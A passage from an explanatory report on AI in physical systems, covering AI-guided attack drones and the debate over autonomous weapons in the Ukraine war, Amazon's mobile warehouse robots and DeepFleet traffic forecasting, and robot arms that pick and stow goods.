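| Launch | Stores any settings for the mission | Decides to attack, picks the area and launches |
| Navigation | Keeps the drone stable and, on some models, helps it find its way without GPS | Flies most FPV drones by video |
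| Search | Highlights possible targets and classifies them | Decides where to look and watches the screen |
| Choice of target | Usually only suggests; a few systems can choose | Picks the target and starts the automatic attack |
| Final approach | Follows the target and steers into it | Watches for as long as the link lasts |

Software has saved the most time in the search for targets. According to InternetUA's summary of a Financial Times report, machine learning can recognise dozens of categories of military object. Early in the war, it could take about 20 minutes from spotting an object to attacking it. Some steps now take less than two minutes, and occasionally seconds, but the times aren't directly comparable because the earlier figure covers the whole process.

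In *Знайшов* (October 2026), a report for Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, Мартищенко quotes an enthusiastic user as saying that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a small square around it when the pilot may not yet see it. This is level 4 on the ten-level scale from 1978, where the computer recommends and the person decides, but a pilot who can't make out anything inside the square has little to base a decision on.

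### The Fourth Law's TFL-1

Terminal guidance is software that takes over steering from a drone's pilot for the last stretch to a target. It uses the same feedback loop as a robot arm reaching for a towel. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software finds that object in each new picture and corrects the drone's course whenever the object drifts from its intended position in the picture. The camera, computer and motors are all on board, so the loop continues if the radio link fails.

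The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes TFL-1, a terminal guidance module that costs about $70. It controls the last 500 metres of a flight, which would take 18 seconds at 100 km/h. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone with a control stick and selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. Once the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car.

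A person therefore chooses the target, which the head of the test team told NPR is one of the safeguards. The module's neural network has learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says this kind of software can also be used to navigate or "to choose a target autonomously". The company has chosen to leave that decision to the pilot, but another manufacturer with similar software could decide differently.

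Dozens of Ukrainian units use the company's own TFL-1 drone, according to NPR, and other manufacturers fit the module too. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that Vyriy Drone, one of the country's largest FPV makers, announced mass production of drones with the company's guidance in September 2025. 24 Kanal's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) covers another model, the Kolibri 10 Advance, which the military approved in July 2026. Azhnyuk predicted in 2025 that most front-line drones would have similar systems within six to nine months. This probably did not happen on time, since the defence ministry still describes putting AI on every front-line drone as a goal.

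The most quoted result for TFL-1 is a rise in the hit rate from 20% to 80%, which DroneXL calls "preliminary brigade-level data". Kirichenko also gives a rate of about 80% for AI-assisted FPV drones in general, but with a starting rate of between 30% and 50%. The starting rates may differ because people count attempts differently. Jajcay wrote that his team hit the intended target on 43% of the sorties it flew, but that the rate was between 20% and 30% if he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference.

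The 80% also needs care, because terminal guidance can't help a drone that never gets close. If q is the share of drones that get near enough for the pilot to lock on, and h is the share of those that then hit, the overall hit rate is

H = q·h

H, the share of launched drones that hit, cannot be greater than q, the share that reach the last 500 metres with the pilot still in control. An 80% hit rate would therefore require at least 80% of drones to get that far. This is hard to reconcile with jamming that brings down 90%, unless most of those drones fail very near the target. Some surely do, since troops put jammers beside what they want to protect, and a drone flying low loses radio contact behind trees and hills. But it seems more likely that the 80% comes from favourable sectors, or counts only drones that had locked on.

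At an assumed price of $500 per drone and a hit rate of 20%, a unit needs five drones on average for each hit, which costs $2,500. With the module, each drone costs $570, and a hit costs about $710 at a hit rate of 80%. Even a much smaller improvement, from 20% to just over 23%, would save money, which helps explain why Ukraine is buying the module before anyone has published a careful trial.

### The Bumblebee and the Hornet

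The Bumblebee is an attack drone from Swift Beat, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company. Ukraine's Khartia brigade has flown it in combat. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the drone's software helps pick out a particular target, lock onto it and guide the drone to impact, and that it can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

"Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finishes an attack that a pilot started, or that no pilot takes part at all. The New York Times described an attack of the first kind, in an article reposted as *Ukranian Drones*. A person chose where the drone, a Bumblebee, would go. The pilot then handed over control, and the drone struck even though it had lost its link. The Times found nothing in Ukraine close to Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. A Khartia captain who introduces new technology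 into the brigade told the newspaper that people think of Skynet when they hear about such drones.

Swift Beat's Hornet, a larger drone with a six-foot wingspan, may do more on its own. In May 2026 Trench Art (2026), a newsletter on military technology, reported that Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps was launching so many Hornets that they sometimes crossed paths as they "autonomously hunt for Russian supply trucks" up to 100 miles behind the front. Taken literally, this means that software routinely searches for the trucks and perhaps chooses which to attack, though the drones could still be sending a picture of each truck to a person for approval.

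There is no reliable public hit rate for either drone. The Hornet's reported scale of use suggests that its users are satisfied, but this is weaker evidence than a count of launches and hits.

### Russia's V2U

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russian forces were using an attack drone called the V2U in the Sumy region of north-eastern Ukraine, and that it could search for and choose targets by itself. If so, the V2U's software can make the choice of target, which TFL-1 leaves to the pilot.

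This account comes from Ukraine, Russia's enemy in the war. Ukrainian specialists can work out what a captured drone is able to do by examining its computer and software, but they know less about how Russian crews set it up or how often they let it choose its own target. There are no reliable figures for how many of these drones are in use or how often they hit their targets.

Other captured drones suggest that the V2U is not the only one of its kind. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the defence ministry adviser, examined an intercepted Russian drone that could find targets on its own and called the technology "our future threat", according to Shevchuk's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*, which draws on BBC Ukraine. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Russia has also partly integrated AI into the strike drones it uses against Ukrainian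 cities.

### Whether drones have killed with no operator

NPR's report of October 2026 describes no strike without an operator, and everyone at The Fourth Law who spoke about targets said that people select them. Radio Svoboda's headline from the same month reads, in translation, "Found – hit. Now without an operator", claiming that the drone finds and hits targets by itself. But the user quoted in the article describes software that points out a target to a person watching a screen. That is good evidence that the software searches for targets, but it doesn't show that the software chooses which ones to attack.

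The most specific claim about such drones comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who told *New Scientist* in 2026 about a test near Bakhmut some two years earlier. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* recounts that soldiers sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions with no video and no link to a pilot. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and one truck had been hit. UNITED24 Media wrote in August 2026 that his statements were still the only evidence of soldiers killed in this way.

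Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology, so he has an interest in its reputation, but he did not oversell it. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) quotes him as saying that it was a test and never went into wider use. Two soldiers and a truck would also be a modest result for ten drones, about three hits in ten if each target took one drone.

The evidence for this account is limited. The drones sent back no video, and because many other weapons were being fired on that front, a later inspection could show that a truck had been hit but not easily which weapon hit it. The date is also uncertain, because Komersant.ua's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* places the test both about two years before June 2026 and during Ukraine's counteroffensive, which took place in 2023. The test also may not have been a world first. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made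 Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link, though it did not confirm that they had killed anyone.

The more serious case may be a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station. LB.ua reported in October that an analysis of the debris showed the drone had used AI to choose its target itself. If so, a weapon in ordinary use, rather than in a test, chose a target at a civilian site. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a drone carried recognition software, and perhaps that it had no working link to its operator. It is harder for them to tell whether someone had marked the petrol station, or something near it, before the link was lost.

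Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC that a fully autonomous system did not exist yet (*The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*). In the same report, Azhnyuk described one in which a soldier would press a button in a phone app and the drone would find a target, drop its explosives, assess the damage and return. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by such machines had "not yet arrived", but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

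These statements are consistent with the Bakhmut test if they describe normal practice. A few drones have probably searched for, chosen and struck targets with no operator, and some Russian models may now do so regularly. Public evidence does not establish that either army relies on such strikes.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what the law requires

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected.

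The definition depends on who selects the target, not who steers. NPR's test drone was therefore semi-autonomous, even though nobody touched the controls for the last stretch. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the Bakhmut drones were autonomous, although they were probably cruder.

A drone is harder to classify when its operator chooses only a type of target and an area before launch. Suppose an operator tells a drone to attack military trucks on a certain ten kilometres of road, and the software selects which truck to attack and when. The drone seems autonomous under the directive, because no person picked that truck. But the directive also lets semi-autonomous weapons attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so a government that preferred the semi-autonomous label could argue that trucks on one road are such a group.

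The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It binds only the American military. UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on autonomous weapons, so these seem to be operating rules rather than a settled position.

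International talks have produced no treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026. In August of that year states were still negotiating, and their expert group was due to report to a review conference in November. Under the convention, a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, so no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons could be in force at the end of 2026, whatever the conference decided.

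The general law of war still applies. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that "there's a need, clearly, for clarity" about how these duties apply when software makes part of the decision.

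### The arguments over letting machines choose

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, calls autonomous target selection "a moral line that should not be crossed". On this view, it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, because it does not understand what it is doing and cannot choose to show mercy. Azhnyuk rejects the idea that his drones are killer robots. He told NPR that they are "just sort of calculators" and that a human decides how to use them, as with fire or steel.

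Azhnyuk's answer is convincing for TFL-1, where a pilot has looked at the car and picked it, but much less so for the Bakhmut drones. The people who launched those drones chose a place and accepted that the drones would attack whatever the software recognised there. That could include soldiers who had dropped their weapons or were lying wounded, whom the law forbids attacking.

A more practical objection concerns mistakes. McAuliffe worries that the pressure to deploy autonomous drones will push aside human decisions about sparing civilians and using proportionate force. How serious this is depends on the place as well as the software. Say that a program correctly flags a share d of military vehicles and wrongly flags a share f of civilian ones. If M military and C civilian vehicles are on a road, the civilian share of everything it flags is

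f·C / (f·C + d·M)

If d is 95% and f is 5%, figures chosen only for illustration, the civilian share is 0.6% on a road with 90 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. With the same program, it rises to 32% on a road with 10 military vehicles and 90 civilian ones. Ukraine can fairly reply that few civilians still drive in the zone nearest the front, but that reply gets weaker as drones fly further. The Hornet looks for targets 100 miles behind the line, in an area that includes occupied towns where people live and work.

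Many proposals would address this by keeping a person "in the loop" to approve each attack. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls that "a nonsensical argument", because operators feel constant pressure to defer to a fast system that seems authoritative. He may be overstating it, since an operator who sees a school bus inside the square can still refuse, and the rule gives them some authority to do so. But approval is a weak safeguard if the operator has two seconds and a blurred picture, so the rule would also have to cover how much the operator can see and how long they have to decide.

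Ukraine's case for going ahead starts with the threat to its survival. It has been invaded, it is short of soldiers, and jamming has stopped a large share of the drones that are its cheapest effective weapon. Hoskins, though sceptical, accepts that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Russia is developing the same technology, and if Ukraine alone held back, its soldiers would suffer for it.

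The need to overcome jamming is a strong argument for terminal guidance but a weaker one for letting software choose the target, because a drone with terminal guidance can already get through jamming near the target after a pilot has selected it. Letting software choose helps mainly when the link fails earlier, when the target is too far away for a good link, or when there are too few pilots. The Hornet's success against supply trucks may depend on these advantages.

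Supporters of a ban can also point to warnings from Ukraine's leaders. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the UN in 2026 that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has warned about losing control of military AI, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* (2026). Both men still equip drones with AI, which is consistent with their warnings if they want limits that also bind Russia.

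Such limits would be difficult to check. A drone that waits for a pilot to choose the target may look the same from the outside as one that doesn't, and an army could convert one to the other with a software update. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but they would need a drone's code or mission records to tell how it picked a target. A ban could still deter some manufacturers and exporters and give courts a basis for prosecution after a war, as with other weapons rules that nobody can verify in the field.

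Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a middle course. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and human supervision. TFL-1 would remain legal if a pilot chose the target. Most interceptor drones, which attack other drones, would probably remain legal too. UNITED24 Media credits them with nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills. The proposal would not allow the ten drones at Bakhmut, but it might allow a Hornet restricted to military trucks on one road if few civilians used the road, even though the strikes would still kill the drivers.

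## Amazon's mobile robots and the software that routes them

Amazon's warehouse robots have no drivers, whereas the Ukrainian battalion that Korshak visited needed some 200 people to run a few dozen ground robots. Amazon has the advantage of controlling the ground. It lays out a flat floor as a grid, keeps people off most of it and tracks every robot's position. Routing the robots is hard because one floor can hold a couple of thousand of them, and any of them can get in another's way.

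### Moving the shelf to the person

In 2012 Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Until then, employees had walked the aisles to find each item in an order. A Kiva robot lifted a whole shelving unit, called a pod, from underneath and carried it to a workstation, where an employee took out the item.

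This avoided the problem of grasping single items. A book and a bottle of shampoo need different grips, and Huxiu points out that employees still worked out how to pick up each one. The robot only had to lift a pod, and every pod has the same underside whatever is on its shelves. Amazon could therefore automate the walking long before robot hands were good enough to do the picking.

The current shelf carrier, Hercules, lifts about 567 kg. It is 20 cm tall, about 10 cm shorter than its predecessor, which leaves more room for stock, and it has half as many parts. Another model, Pegasus, sorts packages. It carries one at a time on a small conveyor belt and drops it down the chute for its destination.

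Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots, Which Is Bad News*, compares the fleet with a workforce of 1.5 million. That is about two robots for every three employees, though many of those employees don't work in warehouses. Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge of Amazon Robotics, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that most of the robots move things around. Huxiu reports from the interview that only a few thousand are arms that pick up goods or parcels, which is less than one per cent of the fleet.

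### Fenced floors and Proteus

Amazon keeps Hercules and a larger model, Titan, inside set areas. Nearly everything that moves there is a robot the company controls, so the software has a planned route for each one. A person who walked in would be an obstacle whose route the software had not planned.

Proteus works outside these areas. When Amazon unveiled it in June 2022, *The Amazon robots are here* (Mui, 2022) described it as Amazon's first robot that could work alongside people without a cage. It uses its own sensors to steer around people while moving carts of packages, which can weigh nearly 400 kg.

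Amazon calls Proteus its "first fully autonomous mobile robot", which is a little misleading because Hercules also drives itself. Unlike Hercules, Proteus can cope with people, who stop and turn without warning. By June 2026 it worked at 25 American sites, only around the loading docks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). The great majority of the million robots must therefore still work apart from people.

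### Two robots and one aisle

Suppose two robots arrive at opposite ends of an aisle at the same moment. The aisle is one robot wide and takes 10 seconds to cross. If both enter, they meet in the middle and neither can continue, which engineers call a deadlock. To prevent this, the software reserves the aisle for one robot, and the other waits 10 seconds.

Amazon's researchers measure the effect of such waits as the share of travel time that robots lose to each other:

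delay = (t_total − t_free) / t_total

Here t_total is the time the trips took, and t_free is the time they would have taken if robots could pass through one another. The two robots took 50 seconds instead of 40, so the delay is 20%.

Now suppose that ten robots arrive together, five at each end, and the software lets them through one at a time from alternate ends. The second waits 10 seconds, the third 20 and the last 90. For n robots, the waits add up to

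10 · (0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = 5n(n − 1) seconds

which is 450 seconds for ten robots. Five times as many robots have produced 45 times as much waiting, and the delay has risen to 69%.

If the five robots at one end go through in a convoy, one second apart, and the other five follow once the aisle is clear, the waiting falls from 450 seconds to 90. But robots waiting at the mouth of an aisle can still queue back across a junction and delay robots that don't need the aisle, making them late to deliver their pods to the workstations.

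No computer can find the best plan for a full floor of robots by trying every combination of moves. If each robot has five options at each step, such as moving forward, turning or waiting, two robots have 25 combinations and ten have almost 10 million. Programmers use shortcuts instead. In prioritised planning, the software plans one robot's route at a time, avoiding the routes it has already planned. In conflict-based search, it plans every route separately, looks for collisions and replans one of the two robots involved. Amazon's researchers write that such methods often work well with simplified robots but scale poorly once they have to account for how real machines move.

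### What DeepFleet predicts

*DeepFleet* (2025) describes four neural networks that forecast how a fleet of robots will move. Amazon wrote the robots' software itself, but Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing, because the fleet already uses all the available time to plan its routes. A trained network can estimate the result quickly. Amazon also hopes that a network trained to predict traffic will be a good starting point for other jobs, much as language models trained to predict the next word proved useful for many tasks.

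The data come from working warehouses and show a robot's position, heading and destination at each moment, and whether it is carrying anything. A network uses the recent data to predict the next step, and the program feeds that prediction back in to predict the step after it.

The robot-centric model predicts the next action of one robot at a time, giving a probability for each action the robot might take. It uses data on that robot, the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor locations and the 100 nearest objects, such as pods and chargers. A simple program then carries out the predicted actions, making a robot wait if another has already reserved the space it needs. The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but it uses data on every other robot and the whole floor.

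The image-floor model represents the floor as a picture with one pixel for each location. It predicts the next picture, including how far each robot has moved, which way it faces and whether it is loaded. The graph-floor model represents the floor as a graph in which two locations are linked if a robot can move between them. It passes information between linked locations and predicts every robot's next action and resulting state.

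The researchers tested how well the models forecast 60 seconds ahead, using seven days of data from seven floors left out of training. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network, and lower errors are better.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.68 m | 3.4% |
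| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.11 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.02 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.75 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted path and the real one, after aligning their timing as closely as possible. A forecast that sends a robot the right way but a little late therefore has only a small error. The congestion error is the difference between the predicted delay and the real one, as a percentage of the real one. If robots actually lost 20% of their time to delays caused by one another, an error of 3.4% would mean a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%.

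The robot-centric model did best on both measures, though the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. An error of nearly nine metres is several robot lengths, so even the best model could not reliably predict which robot would be in which spot a minute later. It predicted the total amount of congestion nearly correctly, but it may still have put the traffic jams in the wrong aisles, and a router would need their locations.

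The image-floor model clearly failed, predicting robots that jumped about the floor from one second to the next, even though it had about 70 times as many parameters as the graph-floor model and more training data. The researchers suspect the image-processing method, because it summarises areas of a picture while robots interact at the level of single pixels. The gap between the robot-centric and robot-floor models is harder to interpret, since the robot-centric model had about seven times as much data. The researchers acknowledge that the differences in size make direct comparison difficult. They compare the four models only with one another, so the results do not show how much better any of them is than a crude forecast, such as assuming that every robot takes the shortest route at its usual speed.

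The two designs that the team tested further both improved with more data and larger networks. Based on the graph-floor results, the researchers estimate that a model with about a billion parameters should train on 6.6 million recorded stretches of floor activity, which would take a few weeks on a small cluster of computers. This is a large extrapolation, since that model would be nearly 80 times the size of the one in the table.

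### Amazon's 10% figure

Amazon said in 2025 that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel times by 10%. The *DeepFleet* paper does not test this claim. All its experiments compare forecasts with recordings, and no model directs a robot in any of them.

The robot-centric model learns by imitating robots run by Amazon's existing software, much as a policy learns from demonstrations. A perfect copy would reproduce today's traffic, including the jams. To make traffic faster, Amazon has to act on the model's forecasts, for example by predicting the traffic for two possible assignments of robots to pods and choosing the one with less waiting. The new assignments would then create traffic unlike the training data, and the forecasts might get worse.

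Near the beginning, Amazon Science's article says that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion, making robot deployments 10% more efficient. At the end, however, it says that the team is using the models "initially" to predict congestion and that assigning robots to tasks is a longer-term goal. The 10% may come from a trial or an internal estimate, but Amazon has not explained how it measured the gain or what it compared DeepFleet with.

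The figure is still plausible. If robots spend 20% of their travel time waiting for each other, as in the two-robot example, DeepFleet could cut total travel time by 10% by halving the waiting. Choosing a nearer robot for each job would save some more. The same building would not necessarily ship 10% more orders, though, because output also depends on how fast people at the workstations can pick items.

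### A Proteus that takes written requests

In June 2026 Amazon showed a new version of Proteus that employees can direct in ordinary language, using "text-based prompts". An employee describes what needs moving, and Dresser says the robot then "figures out the priority, the route, the timing". Amazon also intends it to work anywhere on a site, for instance carrying containers between workstations.

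The priority is the most interesting of these three decisions. Amazon's robots have chosen routes since 2012, but a supervisor or central software has usually decided which of several carts should go first. A robot that decides this from a typed sentence has to judge what the employee cares about, though the employee still supplies the goal. A later section covers how well language models have turned requests into plans.

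It is unknown how well the new Proteus does this. Amazon was still testing it in its own laboratories when it announced the robot, and planned to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027. The company gave no error rate and did not explain what happens when a request is vague or when two employees ask for different things at once.

### What people still do

People still do most of the handling. At a workstation, an employee takes each item from the pod Hercules has brought, and others put new stock onto the shelves. The top compartments of a pod are about 2.4 metres up, so employees have to climb a ladder to reach them. Amazon is starting to give this job to robot arms. Employees also check quality and manage the flow of stock.

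Robots also create some technical work. Amazon says its highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more people in reliability, maintenance and engineering. That figure does not show whether total employment rose or fell. GeekWire cites Wall Street Journal figures that Amazon had about 670 employees per facility in 2024, the fewest in at least 16 years. Packages shipped per employee rose from 175 a year to nearly 3,870 over a decade. Robots probably explain only part of that rise, because during the same period Amazon took over much of the delivery work it had paid other carriers to do.

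Hundreds of robots work at an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, and some employees there have moved into technical roles. A senior manager at the warehouse was less sure about what comes next than Amazon has been in its announcements. When asked whether robots could eventually replace warehouse jobs, including his own, he answered "Who knows?", according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026).

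The employees who remain no longer have to walk to the pods, because robots bring the pods to them, but they also lose the short breaks from lifting and reaching that walking gave them. A study in the journal *ILR Review*, summarised in 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries of the kind linked to repetitive movement. In posts on Reddit, employees described the robotic sites as easier on the body but more mentally tiring.

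The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, had earlier found higher injury rates at the robotic sites in data from 2017 to 2020. Amazon calls such findings flawed and out of date. It says that since 2019 its rate of recorded incidents has fallen by 43% and its rate of injuries that keep people off work by 70%, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Those figures cover the whole company, so they could be correct even if robotic warehouses still cause more minor injuries than the others.

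## Robot arms that pick, stow and pack goods in warehouses

When a mobile robot brings a shelf to a workstation, a person usually still takes out the item. Amazon's few thousand robot arms are a tiny part of its fleet, partly because grasping is hard and partly because one arm can serve a whole queue of shelf carriers. Even a warehouse without human pickers would therefore need far more carriers than arms.

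### Why grasping is harder than carrying

Unlike a robot that carries shelves, an arm has to handle objects that differ in shape, weight and stiffness, and that lie against other objects that shift when touched. *Vulcan Pick*, a paper by Park, Kulick and colleagues at Amazon Robotics, says a single building stocks millions of different products. The range changes too often for engineers to prepare a model of each one. A camera also can't show how heavy a package is or which end is heavier.

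The engineers behind Amazon's Vulcan arm meet every Friday to watch videos of their robots failing. Church, in *No Guarantee Jobs Will Remain In Amazon's Robot Rollout*, describes one robot squeezing yoghurt pouches too hard and another making ten shampoo bottles fall out when it picked one from a shelf. The robots have particular trouble with tennis balls.

Amazon used to run a yearly contest for picking robots. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the winner handled about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person. Park and colleagues note that the winning method in 2017 succeeded on 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt. Robots have improved a great deal since then, but *CARVS* (October 2026), a paper on routing warehouse robots, still gave unreliable grippers as the reason people pick and pack in modern warehouses while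 robots carry the goods.

Reliability matters because the arms handle so many items. At 400 picks an hour, a 5% failure rate leaves 20 items an hour for a person to sort out.

### Robin's estimate of success

Robin takes sealed packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and puts them one at a time on mobile robots, which carry them off for sorting. This is the easiest of Amazon's grasping jobs. The packages are mostly boxes, envelopes and plastic bags, and Robin can start with whichever looks easiest, though its choice matters little because it has to move the whole pile.

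*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) explains how the robot arm Robin chooses its picks. Robin's tool has eight suction cups that the software can switch on separately. A camera points down at the pile, and a neural network outlines each package and classifies its material. The software then lists possible picks, each with a contact point, an angle and a set of active cups. For each pick, it calculates a few properties, such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface, the number of active cups and how well the cups line up with the surface.

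A second model turns those properties into a probability of success. It consists of decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no tests, and training adds them one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The engineers trained it on about 395,000 recorded picks, and deliberately included a high proportion of failures because failures are rare in normal work. A package gets the score of its best pick:

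P(package) = max P(pick)

The software goes down the ranking, checks whether the arm can make each pick without hitting anything, and carries out the first one that passes. Then the camera takes a new picture and the process starts again. The learned part only ranks the options, and conventional software plans the movement.

Before this, Robin ranked packages by rules that engineers had written. One rule put packages that nothing else covered first and, among those, preferred the highest. Amazon compared several methods on working robots:

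| How Robin ranked the packages | Picks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Least covered first, then highest | 1,158,353 | 92.28% |
| Least covered first, then learned estimate | 1,156,697 | 92.78% |
| Learned estimate only | 1,160,005 | 93.73% |

The gain of 1.45 percentage points means 19% fewer failures, and with more than a million picks in each group, it is too large to be due to chance. At the fleet's peak volume during the study, 5 million packages a day, it would prevent about 70,000 failed picks daily. The learned estimate worked best when it replaced the engineers' rule completely. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule favoured tall packages, which are often unstable.

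The model's estimate was higher for a successful pick than for a failed one about 76% of the time when both were near the centre of a package, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the failures the model missed came from worn suction cups, and its data did not record that wear. A network that saw only a colour picture of the package scored 57% on the same test. The paper gives a higher success rate, 98%, for more than 200 million packages in regular production, so the 93.73% is most useful for comparison with the old rule.

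Robin's picks also provide training data for its next version. A model trained on recent picks did better than one trained on older picks, although the recent set was also larger. Like Ambi's sorting machines, Robin learns only when a new version is trained.

### Sparrow and single items

Sparrow, which Amazon introduced in 2022, handles products before they are packed. Its suction cups may have to hold a book, a folded shirt and a bottle of cleaning fluid in quick succession.

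One of Sparrow's jobs is to tidy stock. In Sequoia, a storage system that Amazon started using at a Houston warehouse in 2023, mobile robots bring containers of goods to a machine that presents them to employees between thigh and chest height. The employees take out what customers have ordered, which leaves the containers partly empty. According to Huxiu, Sparrow then combines the remaining items so that full containers go back into storage. This work can usually wait if a grasp fails, because employees have already picked the items customers are waiting for.

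Dresser also said in the Ars Technica interview of 12 October 2026 that Sparrow now uses foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, to handle the variety of products. According to Huxiu's account of the interview, the aim is to avoid writing separate rules for every kind of item. Amazon has not published a success rate for Sparrow comparable to Robin's.

Its researchers describe a related method for arms with several suction cups in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025). A network first learns to reconstruct colour, depth and other image data from the warehouse. The researchers then train it to judge possible picks, so it can find useful visual features that nobody has listed in advance. In any working warehouse, though, the arm tries only one or a few of the possible picks in each scene, so there is no record of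 whether the others would have worked.

### How Vulcan stows by touch

Each compartment of Amazon's fabric pods usually holds two to eight items, often stacked or hidden behind each other. Elastic bands across the front stop them falling out. Amazon built the Vulcan robot for these compartments, especially the awkward highest and lowest ones.

Earlier arms mostly moved through free space and touched only the top of a pile. Vulcan has to push things, so its tools carry sensors that measure force and torque (twisting force) along six axes. Amazon Science's *How Amazon’s Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions* explains that these sensors let the arm pull back before it presses too hard.

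Vulcan uses one tool to stow items and another to pick them. Amazon compares the stowing tool to "a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener". The ruler slides into a compartment and pushes the existing items to one side. Two paddles hold the new item, and small conveyor belts inside them feed it into the gap. The arm first estimates the free space with a camera, then refines the estimate by feeling how far the items move.

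*Stow* (2025) reports more than 500,000 attempts to stow items in a working warehouse. The system worked at about the speed of a person, and over 85% of attempts succeeded. It could choose among compartments and used an estimate of risk to avoid difficult ones. It still damaged some items, especially books.

### From camera image to motion in Vulcan's picking system

Vulcan has less freedom when picking, because it must take the specific item a customer ordered from the compartment that holds it. Park and colleagues describe a station in which several arms share the work.

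1. **Filtering requests.** Towers elsewhere in the warehouse photograph the pods. Software uses these pictures to check whether it can identify the item, whether anything blocks it, whether there is room to move it out, and whether a suction cup could hold it. Requests that fail go straight to people.

2. **Opening the bands.** A mobile robot brings the pod. One arm photographs the compartment, and a network estimates the gap between the bands and the items behind them. A second arm inserts a hook where the gap is safest and lifts the bands, using up to 70 newtons, roughly the weight of 7 kg.

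3. **Finding the item.** A camera on the picking arm takes a new picture with depth. A network outlines every item and predicts whether it is free, under something or behind something. Another turns each outline into a list of numbers, which the software compares with lists made from earlier photographs of the products. Similar lists should mean the same product, so the system can recognise an item that was not in its training data.

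4. **Building a model of the space.** The software divides the compartment into cells 4 mm wide and stores in each one the distance to the nearest surface. The number is positive in open space and negative behind a surface. If any point of the tool would land in a cell with a negative number, the planned pick would cause a collision.

5. **Choosing a grasp.** The software looks for flat patches on the item and generates about 1,000 possible picks, including some that approach at a slight angle. It discards those that would hit something or touch a neighbouring item, then ranks the rest by rules the engineers wrote.

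6. **Pulling the item out.** The arm applies suction, moves the item to the middle of the compartment, lifts it over the front edge and drops it on a conveyor. During the movement the camera tracks every item ten times a second. If the suction fails, the arm can try again at the item's new position. If a neighbouring item starts to come out too, the arm pushes both back.

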